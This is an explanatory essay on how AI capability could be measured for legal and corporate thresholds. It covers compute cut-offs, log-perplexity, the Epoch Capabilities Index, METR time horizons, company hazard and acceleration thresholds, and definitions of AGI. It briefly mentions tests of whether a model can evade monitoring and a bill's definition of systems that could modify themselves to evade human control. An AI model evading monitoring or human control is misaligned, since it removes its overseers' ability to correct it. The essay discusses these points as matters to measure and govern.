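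In place of a single limit on loss, Kaplan proposes a combination of measures, which IT之家 lists:

- an index such as the ECI, which scores models after all their training
- direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring
- estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research
- outside auditors who work inside the company
- a waiting period before a company uses a new frontier model to develop the next one

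The first three are measurements, and the other two are safeguards that could apply whatever the measurements were. The list addresses the inversions, because o3 would rank above GPT-4.5 on the index. But a developer can measure loss during pretraining and stop before the model reaches a limit, whereas it can score a model on an index only once the model can take the tests. By then, the model may already be capable of causing harm inside the company. Loss is therefore worth keeping as an early signal, even if it isn't the deciding measure.

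### One text, no actions

Predicting text can be described in Legg and Hutter's terms as a single environment. The agent assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, observes the token that follows, and receives a reward that increases with the probability it gave that token. OpenAI's measure is the average performance in that environment on a fixed text, whereas universal intelligence adds up performance in every computable environment.

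This makes log-perplexity much easier to use. Nobody has to find a shortest program, choose a reference machine or cut off an infinite sum, and two people with the same model and text will get the same answer. It also avoids the high floor that lets a thermostat get most of the available score. A predictor that treats 200,000 possible tokens as equally likely has a log-perplexity of 12.2, far worse than a modern language model would get.

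However, the choice of text now plays the role of the reference machine by determining which skills count, as Pachocki's warning about GPT-2 and GPT-3 indicates. A company that trains mostly on legal documents could object to a test on code. Alexander's argument that a copied list of actions can match the best player in any one predictable environment also applies. A model that had memorised OpenAI's code would predict it almost perfectly and might be useless at everything else, so the measure works only as long as the text stays secret.

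An agent's actions normally affect what happens next, and much of intelligence is choosing actions with those effects in mind. In text prediction, the next token is already fixed, so the model's prediction cannot change it. The model never has to explore, take a risk, recover from a mistake or stick to a plan. Its only objective is to predict the text accurately, and the text may itself be wrong. To predict chess games between beginners, a model has to predict their blunders, and a model that correctly predicts a popular myth will repeat it. PYMNTS cites Google DeepMind researchers who say that low perplexity does not prove that a model is accurate.

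A model that can predict the moves of both beginners and masters must have learned a lot about which moves are good and which are bad. Reinforcement learning can then teach it to play like the masters, or better. Similarly, OpenAI trained o3 to use what it knew to achieve results, which is probably why it could improve so much on GPT-4o without predicting text any better.

Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that humans were worse at predicting the next token than even a small version of GPT-3, a model that nobody would call more intelligent than a person. Loss can help rank similarly built language models, but human performance on this task does not provide a baseline for general intelligence. Regulators would therefore need another measurement to judge how far an AI system exceeds human ability.

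## What do present thresholds measure?

Thresholds in AI laws are based on the number of computing operations used to train a model, and those in published company safety policies are mostly based on tests for particular dangerous skills. None appears to use universal intelligence or any other complexity-weighted measure.

The closest link to the formal tradition is *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU on how to recognise a general-purpose AI model. Hernández-Orallo, who helped to design the C-test and the anytime test, is one of its four authors. The framework grades a model in four broad areas, such as quantitative and logical reasoning, by the demands of the tasks it can handle, and then combines the grades into one measure of generality. It doesn't use program lengths. The study is outside advice, not the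 policy of the European Commission, which enforces the EU's rules on these models.

Burden and colleagues leave open how to combine the grades. Suppose a model gets 5, 5, 5 and 1. The ordinary average is 4, the geometric mean is 3.3, and the harmonic mean, which gives the most weight to low grades, is 2.5. With a cut-off at 3, the model would count as general-purpose under the first two methods but not the third.

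### Counting operations

Training compute is the number of elementary calculations, mostly multiplications and additions, that a developer's computers perform to train a model. Pretraining a typical language model takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token of text. A model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs

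6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) ≈ 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations

This is just below the cut-off in two of the three main laws.

| Law | Cut-off (operations) | Main duties | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish safety information, report critical incidents | In force since January 2026 |
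| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Similar to California's | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 |

California counts compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. It also has a revenue threshold: only developers with annual revenue above $500 million have to publish a full framework for managing catastrophic risks. A small company and a large one that train identical models can therefore have different duties.

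The EU's rules have the strongest penalties. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act postponed many rules for high-risk uses of AI, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that the duties for general-purpose models kept their original timetable.

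Regulators chose compute partly because they can estimate it before training begins, when no one can yet test the model. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) gives three more reasons. More compute reliably produced better models. Large training runs need scarce chips and a lot of energy, which regulators can track. Only a few rich companies can afford such runs, so the rules don't burden everyone else.

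Compute was also meant to be a first filter. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using it to decide which developers must notify regulators and evaluate their models. The evaluation results would then help determine the safeguards. The paper also expects regulators to update the cut-offs and add other measures. A rough indicator is acceptable as a first filter if it rarely misses a dangerous model.

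### Why compute became a weaker guide

When the EU drafted its law, pretraining accounted for 90–99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now get much of a model's ability by using a strong model to generate training data for a weaker one or training a smaller model to imitate a larger one (distillation), and by adding reinforcement learning for reasoning.

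Suppose a company uses 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a large model and then 5 × 10²⁴ to train a small one on the large one's answers. The small model may gain much of the large model's skill with a fortieth of the compute. If the count covers only the second training run, it falls below even the EU's cut-off. To deal with part of this problem, the AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, but a regulator then has to decide how much of the large model's training belongs in the total.

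Training methods also improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of around six each year. At that rate, a capability that requires 10²⁶ operations today will require 10²⁵ in about 15 months. A fixed compute cut-off therefore corresponds to a higher level of capability each year.

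Finally, what a model can do depends partly on how much computing it uses after training, which training compute does not include. A model has the same training compute whether it gets a minute or a week to find a security hole. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that raising the limit on computing in its tests changed both measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks agents could solve. AISI's *More compute, more capability* also cites earlier results suggesting that modest limits understate what models can do in cybersecurity.

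In December 2026, replying to OpenAI's proposal for limits based on log-perplexity, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. IT之家 reports that many took far fewer. The figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities.

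Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, said that a cut-off of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone could miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. He said it had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside regulation. Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and has recommended 10²⁵ since June 2026. McCandlish expects the lower cut-off to bring more of Anthropic's models under regulation, perhaps more than most competitors', because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently.

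The disclosure doesn't show that Anthropic is exempt from California's law. A commenter on backslashN's post points out that the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10²⁶ operations, and a developer needs only one such model to be covered. But the law's duties for individual models wouldn't apply to those below the threshold. The disclosure also covers only one unusually efficient company, and other developers keep their figures secret.

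A fixed cut-off can be too broad as well as too narrow. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ training operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10²⁶. Many will be ordinary models by then. They expected that a rule covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far would capture a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year. This would keep the number manageable, but a model could leave the regulated group without becoming any safer, because a competitor had trained a bigger one.

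### "High-impact capabilities"

The EU AI Act ultimately classifies general-purpose models by capability or impact, not compute. Under Article 51, a model falls into the stricter class if suitable methods, including benchmarks, show that it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. Using more than 10²⁵ operations in training only creates a presumption that the model has high impact capabilities. The developer can argue that its model does not pose systemic risks, and the Commission can designate a model that used less compute.

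The EU AI Act's *Recital 111* describes high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard is relative. Read literally, it covers only the most advanced models, and it rises with each new leader. The Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. That threshold is fixed, so it falls further behind the best models as they improve.

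Lawyers also disagree about whether capability alone is enough to place a model in the stricter class. The wording of Article 51 suggests that it is, but *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that the model must also present "systemic risk", which the Act defines separately. On that reading, a very capable model that could not cause large-scale harm would stay outside the class, and no general intelligence score could determine its status.

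For its own decisions, the Commission has to consider seven criteria in an annex to the law, including the number of parameters, the training data, the kinds of input and output, and the number of users. Only one criterion concerns compute. Another covers benchmarks and evaluations, including how well a model can learn new, distinct tasks. This is the closest the Act comes to Chollet's idea of intelligence, but the Act doesn't specify how to measure such learning or how much weight to give it.

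The biology model ESM3 shows why the extra criteria matter. It works with proteins and took about 10²⁴ operations to train, a tenth of the EU's cut-off. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could still designate it, because it could help with some steps towards a biological weapon. It is debatable whether such a specialised model counts as general-purpose. But a low score for general ability would be accurate for ESM3 and would not reflect the concern about weapons.

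*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) suggests how the EU could measure capability directly. An evaluator would run a model on a varied set of benchmarks of knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. Principal component analysis, a statistical technique, would then find the weighted combination of scores that best captures the differences among existing models. A model would count as having high-impact capabilities if its weighted score reached that of a chosen reference model.

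They use GPT-4o as the reference in their example but leave the choice to the authorities, who would have to consider law, policy and risk. They also recommend updating the benchmarks, reference and cut-off every six months, and warn that researchers have not fully shown how to interpret the results.

The weights in this method depend on how the sampled models happen to differ, not on which skills can do harm. If all the models were equally good at helping with biological weapons, a benchmark of that skill would get no weight, because it wouldn't help to tell them apart. Legg and Hutter's weights, which come from program length, don't reflect danger either.

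### Thresholds for particular hazards

AI companies' policies usually start with a scenario in which a model contributes to harm. The company works out which ability the model would need, tests for it, and links the result to safeguards such as stronger filters or better protection against theft.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is typical. A model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it can meaningfully help a novice with basic technical training create a known threat. It reaches that level in cybersecurity if it can carry out complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automatically find and exploit important vulnerabilities. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing a model that reaches "High" in either area.

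These cut-offs are descriptions rather than scores, so someone has to judge whether test results meet them. In May 2025 Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 had reached the company's threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it applied stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule that out.

Hazard thresholds are useful because they are closely tied to the harm. They can cover a narrow system that would do badly on any general measure, and exclude a highly capable one that lacks the relevant skill. However, the company needs a separate scenario and test for each hazard, and may not think of every hazard.

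Some of these policies still used general measures. Anthropic's 2025 policy required a full assessment when a model's "effective compute" had grown fourfold since the last assessment. Effective compute is the training compute that older methods would have needed to get the same result, so it accounts for better algorithms. A fourfold increase was a reason to test again for abilities in biology and hacking, which effective compute does not measure.

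### A threshold on speed

Companies also have thresholds for AI that automates AI research, and these come much closer to measuring general capability. The danger is that AI progress becomes too fast for people to understand and control, so the policies have to define fast progress.

| Company and version of policy | What counts as a dangerous acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Effective compute grows as much in one year as in two average years from 2018 to 2024, or about 1,000-fold |
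| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | AI progress is substantially faster than from 2020 to 2024, for example twice as fast |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | An improvement like that from o1 to o3 takes a fifth as long as in 2024, for several months |

OpenAI's entry is its "Critical" level, which a model can also reach by being a superhuman research scientist.

A rule of this type needs an interval scale, because a ranking can't show whether improvements are getting larger. Effective compute provides one by stipulation, and the Epoch Capabilities Index is an attempt to derive one from benchmark results.

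### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A single benchmark can't track AI progress for long, because it is too hard for early models and too easy for later ones. The index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, to compare models that took different benchmarks. It links old and new benchmarks through models that have taken several of them.

As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, each model has an ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

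1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

If the model's ability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores change around that point.

For example, the AI benchmark WeirdML has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.08. GPT-5 has an ability of 150, which is 4.6 points above that difficulty. Multiplying 4.6 by 0.08 gives 0.368, and 1 / (1 + e^(−0.368)) is 0.59. GPT-5 should therefore score 59%. If every task counts equally, this is also the probability that it solves a randomly chosen task. ARC-AGI has the same difficulty but a slope of 0.21, so GPT-5's expected score on it is 72%. A model needs about 35 more points of ability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

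A computer estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes together by searching for the values that best reproduce all the recorded scores. The original version, by Ho and colleagues, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. The current version also calculates how uncertain each value is.

The scores alone do not determine the scale. Adding ten points to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, because only the differences matter. Doubling all abilities and difficulties while halving the slopes also leaves them unchanged. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 by definition, and its *FAQ* states that absolute values are meaningless by themselves. In theory, however, a gain of ten points should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

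That equality depends on the assumed S-shaped curve and on the assumption that one number can describe an AI model. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the second assumption is false but made it for simplicity. It works fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, their statistical model explained an average of 81% of the variation. Ability on the index also closely followed METR's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that an AI model can complete at a given success rate.

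Among the exceptions, Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while some Gemini models showed the reverse. The difficulty axis has problems too. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI models, so no single order of difficulty fits both. It uses four axes instead. A regulator comparing AI with people on the original index would have the same problem.

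The index also independently supports Kaplan's main objection to limits on log-perplexity. In Ho and colleagues' results, which use public benchmarks, GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 on the original scale, below o1 at 2.28 and o3 at 2.51, although it predicted text better than either.

The index would be hard to use as a legal cut-off because Epoch AI fits all the data together, so a model's score can shift slightly when other models take new tests. A company could comply with a limit one month and break it the next without changing its model. Freezing the benchmarks and the fitted values would prevent this, but the frozen benchmarks would soon be too easy for new models. Epoch AI also warns that highly specialised models can get a low score despite being very capable in their field, so a cut-off based on the index would exempt a system like ESM3.

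### Has progress reached the threshold?

The index is better suited to detecting changes in the rate of progress. Ho and colleagues found that the best models had improved by about 0.55 units a year, or roughly 13 to 16 points on the present scale. In simulations, their method reliably detected a doubling of that rate within two to three months.

Real progress has sped up at least once. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score rose 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The speedup roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. Those three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers. The fourth, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration, possibly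 because models get only five attempts and no outside tools. An acceleration on the index may therefore be narrower than the word "general" implies.

By late 2026, the question was whether Anthropic had crossed its own "dramatic acceleration" threshold. hugobowne writes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* that Anthropic began tracking the index in its evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview. METR then investigated the company with access to internal evidence. According to thezvi's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were improving at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the increase was probably due to AI doing AI research. METR's Ajeya Cotra concluded from the report that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold.

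Her conclusion is plausible, but it depends on the period chosen for comparison. METR's estimate of 1.3 to 3 includes values well below 2, so it could not establish a doubling on its own. However, METR compared recent progress with a period that was already fast. If the pace rose by 90% in 2024 and then doubled, it is now nearly four times the pace of 2022 to 2024. This calculation is rough, because the 90% figure describes the whole industry and the doubling describes one company. It still suggests that a threshold with a baseline before 2024 is easier to reach than METR's estimate implies.

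The estimate also depends on which models are included. thezvi thinks one could argue from public models alone that Mythos was a single jump and the pace otherwise stayed the same, but that unreleased models make this explanation untenable. Adding the latest unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. A threshold on the rate of progress therefore needs data that only the company has.

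METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative from the published version, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. According to the report, researchers at both organizations remained very uncertain how to interpret much of the evidence.

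Faster progress on the index is an indirect sign of automated research, since more computing power or a new idea could also cause it. Anthropic also measures automation directly. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These measures could reveal growing automation before it affects the quality of new models.

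### The AGI clause

The best-known threshold for general intelligence was in a business contract. When Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, its rights to OpenAI's technology excluded artificial general intelligence, or AGI. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had achieved it.

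Of the indicator, cut-off and consequence, only the consequence was clear. The definition didn't list the valuable work or explain how to compare AI with humans at it, and the board of the company that stood to gain made the decision. In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had privately agreed on a financial test, under which OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. Profit is measurable, but it depends on prices, competition and marketing as well as intelligence.

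In October 2025 the two companies changed the clause to require an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032 and include models developed after AGI. Some other rights, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, still depended on the panel's decision. The agreement also allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI itself, but limited the compute it could use if it did so with OpenAI's technology before a declaration. Even here, where the parties could have chosen any measure of intelligence, they used compute for the numerical limit.

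A further revision in April 2026 made OpenAI's payments run until 2030 regardless of its technical progress. The companies replaced a capability threshold with dates and sums of money, which are much easier to verify. This works for two private companies that only need to divide profits, but a safety rule cannot substitute a date for a capability, because a dangerous capability could appear before or after that date.

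### Superintelligence in bills and treaty drafts

Some draft laws and treaties define superintelligence. Under the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, a superintelligent system must work autonomously for long periods in pursuit of broad objectives, match or exceed human cognitive performance in most domains, and potentially be able to modify itself in ways that could evade human control. A system also qualifies if someone could easily modify it to meet all three conditions.

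The first two conditions resemble Legg and Hutter's definition, which is about achieving goals in a wide range of environments. However, the bill has no rule for combining domains, so "most" could mean most school subjects, most jobs or most of the tasks in some benchmark. Developers have to submit a system for evaluation if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations, whether or not it meets the bill's definition, so the bill would miss many of the Claude models of 2026.

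The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025 with the same structure. The treaty defines superintelligence by its consequences, as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, so the operative limits are again on compute. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²².

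The lower cut-off gives a margin of safety against improvements in training methods that weaken other compute limits. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimate, lowering a cut-off from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ gains about two and a half years, but it would ban many models already in use. Both drafts use the definition to explain the rule's purpose, but what they measure is compute.

### Levels of AGI

In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to make such definitions more exact by proposing levels of AGI based on how a system compares with people.

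| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
| 3. Expert | At least as good as the top 10% of skilled adults |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least as good as the top 1% |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

Each level has a narrow version, for one task or a set of tasks, and a general version, for a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A chess program can be superhuman in the narrow sense and have no general level. Morris and colleagues placed the chatbots of 2023 at the first general level. They treated autonomy separately because the same ability carries different risks in a tool that acts only when instructed and in an agent that acts alone.

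Comparing models with skilled people avoids a problem with universal intelligence, on which nobody knows what humans would score. But the levels are ordinal, and the result depends on which tasks the evaluator includes and which people count as skilled. A model that beats every accountant but fails at planning a journey could be at level 1 or level 4, depending on the tasks included. Morris and colleagues described what a suitable benchmark should be like but did not provide one.

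### Ten abilities with equal weights

*A Definition of AGI*, published by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues in October 2025, defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It lists ten abilities taken from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, psychologists' most widely used account of how human mental abilities relate to one another. Each ability contributes up to 10 percentage points to an AI system's overall score.

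| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The profile is more useful than the total because it shows that GPT-5 gained most in reasoning, mathematics and hearing, and that neither model could retain new information between conversations. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that developers often hide this weakness by giving a model a very long text to work from, or a search tool. Comparable scores for the leading models of late 2026 don't appear to be public, so the totals are a poor guide to how close current AI is to 100%.

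Equal weights are easy to understand, but the theory doesn't imply them. Psychologists use the theory to describe differences among people, nearly all of whom have a working long-term memory. A machine that lacks one ability entirely loses only 10 points, although a person who couldn't form new memories would be unable to do most jobs. Hendrycks and colleagues caution that a high total can be misleading if it hides a severe weakness.

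Fares Fourati soon proposed a correction that replaces the ordinary average with a combination of many kinds of average, including some that weak areas lower sharply. GPT-5's score then falls from 57% to about 24% on the same ten results. A contract or law with a 50% threshold would have covered GPT-5 under the ordinary average but not under Fourati's measure.

Neither method can measure how far a system exceeds people. The ten-ability score stops at 100%, the level of a well-educated adult, and Google DeepMind's highest level includes every system that outperforms all humans by any margin. OpenAI's proposal is about limits beyond that point, where comparison with humans no longer distinguishes one system from another.

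## Which skills that matter in deployment do these measures leave out?

Legg and Hutter's formula scores a system only on the rewards it earns across a weighted set of environments. People who deploy the system also need to know what it costs to run, how well it handles vague instructions, and what it does when nobody is rewarding it.

### What the formula cannot register

The formula counts rounds, not time or money, so an agent gets the same score however long it takes over each action. METR has tried to account for cost with its "expenditure horizon", which The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes as the budget at which an AI agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The AI does better on smaller budgets and the human on larger ones.

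METR's test case was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. Human contributors needed about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labour, for each 1% gain in speed. METR let six AI models spend up to $10,000 per run. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. The estimated expenditure horizons ran from $0 to $3,300. A score based only on final speed would rank these models correctly but would not show that a human was the better choice for a $10,000 budget. Newer models may do better.

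In Legg and Hutter's framework, the agent also receives feedback from the environment after every action on how well it is doing. Much valuable work provides no such feedback. METR recently asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

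The formula scores one agent at a time, whereas AI companies run many copies of the same system, which may divide up work or check each other's results. An environment can in principle contain a copy of the agent, but the environment's program would then have to include the agent's. A 100-gigabyte language model is 800 billion bits long, so unless someone found a far shorter description of it, the environment's weight would be around 2 to the power of minus 800 billion. How well copies work together therefore has no noticeable effect on the score.

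Knowledge of our world hardly affects a universal intelligence score either. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) gives an example of one of METR's easiest tasks, which is to say whether credentials.txt, installation_notes.txt, main.py or launcher_win.exe is most likely to contain a password. Most office workers would pick credentials.txt. AIXI has the highest universal intelligence score, but it would have no basis for an answer because it starts out knowing no English. Developers can build that knowledge into an agent, but doing so would hardly raise its score, because English is useless in most of the environments that carry any weight.

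Finally, any average can hide a hazardous skill, even if all tasks have equal weights. Suppose an index averages success at 100 tasks, one of which is shutting down a power grid. If a system goes from never succeeding at this task to always succeeding, its score rises by 0.01. A drop of about one percentage point on each of the other 99 tasks would cancel the gain. Complexity weighting would probably give the skill even less weight than chess.

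Log-perplexity and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) reward knowledge of our world, but neither accounts for cost, and both reduce a system to a single number that can hide a dangerous skill.

### How the test set-up changes the score

A score also depends on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, computing time and further training that an evaluator uses to bring out what a model can do. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol scored several times higher on ARC-AGI-3 when the software let it keep its reasoning between moves.

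Other software changes matter much less. METR (2026) compared its old testing software with a replacement built by the UK's AI Security Institute. With the old software, OpenAI's o3 had a 50% success rate on tasks that take people 94 minutes. With the new software, that figure fell to 78 minutes. GPT-4o's figure fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Only the differences for o3 and GPT-4o were statistically significant, and on a larger set of tasks the old and new software gave nearly identical results. Competent evaluators can therefore get similar scores with different tools, but a set-up that discards something a model relies on can make the model look far weaker than it is.

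Extra computing time helps most when a program can check the answers. If a model solves a task on 10% of its attempts and the attempts are independent, at least one of 20 will succeed 88% of the time. In practice, attempts are not independent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third, so repetition could have helped only with the rest.

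Further training after the main run can change results even more, as OpenAI's reasoning models showed. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) reviewed improvements made after the main run, including tool use, better prompts, and choosing the best of several answers. Most raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A developer, or a thief with a copy of the model, could therefore add a lot of capability cheaply after an evaluator had finished testing.

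### Reliability, measured in human hours

A system that succeeds half the time may be very useful for finding security holes and useless for running payroll. METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to include reliability in a measure of ability. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long humans take, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time.

To find it, METR pays skilled people to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (If two people take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours.) An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results:

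probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon for any other success rate p, as METR shows in a note on its modelling assumptions:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86. On this curve, an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds 20% of the time on ten-hour tasks, 80% of the time on 24-minute tasks, and 99% of the time on tasks of about half a minute. Many jobs require 99% reliability, but METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

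| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The figures for Opus 4.6 come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The last model METR added to this version of the chart was Claude Mythos Preview, in May 2026. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please!, puts that model's time horizon at roughly 16 hours. Its 80% horizon was about 4 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

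The intervals are so wide because the strongest models can do nearly all the tasks, so there is little evidence of where they would start to fail. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed the estimate for Opus 4.6, which he remembered as 14 and a half hours, to something like 8 or 20 hours. The human times are also uncertain because METR had timed people on only five of the set's 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

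In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the psychologist Gary Marcus argues that the time people need is a poor way to describe how difficult a problem is. Multiplying two long numbers, for example, takes a person minutes and a computer almost no time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's data. They found that human time tracks difficulty for AI quite well over the whole range of tasks, but hardly at all among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

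According to *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, METR's horizons describe a task of typical difficulty, and accounting for harder and easier tasks of the same length would make the 80% horizons about ten times shorter. The reanalysis also found that four different growth curves fit the data equally well but give very different forecasts.

The estimated growth rate of METR's time horizons so far is more reliable than the estimated horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could plausibly make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. If METR's testers were all too slow by the same factor, the horizons would be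 too long but would still double at the same rate. The doubling time would be wrong only if the error differed between short and long tasks, for instance because METR had recruited stronger people for the harder ones.

### Are the tasks realistic?

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI could replace knowledge workers. Some of his complaints concern how METR measured the time humans take to complete the tasks. METR recruited people mainly through its own professional network, used about three successful attempts per task, and paid by the hour, which rewards slowness. The complaint about hourly pay is the weakest, since METR also paid bonuses for speed. Witkin also notes that about a third of the tasks in METR's main source had public solutions, which models may have memorised.

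His main objection is that the tasks are unrealistic, and he quotes five differences from real work that METR itself had listed. A program scores every task, no task involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, few penalize a single mistake, and little changes unless the agent acts. Legg and Hutter's formula has omissions similar to the first three. METR's tasks are narrower than the formula on the last two, because the formula's environments include some in which a single mistake cannot be undone and some that change by themselves.

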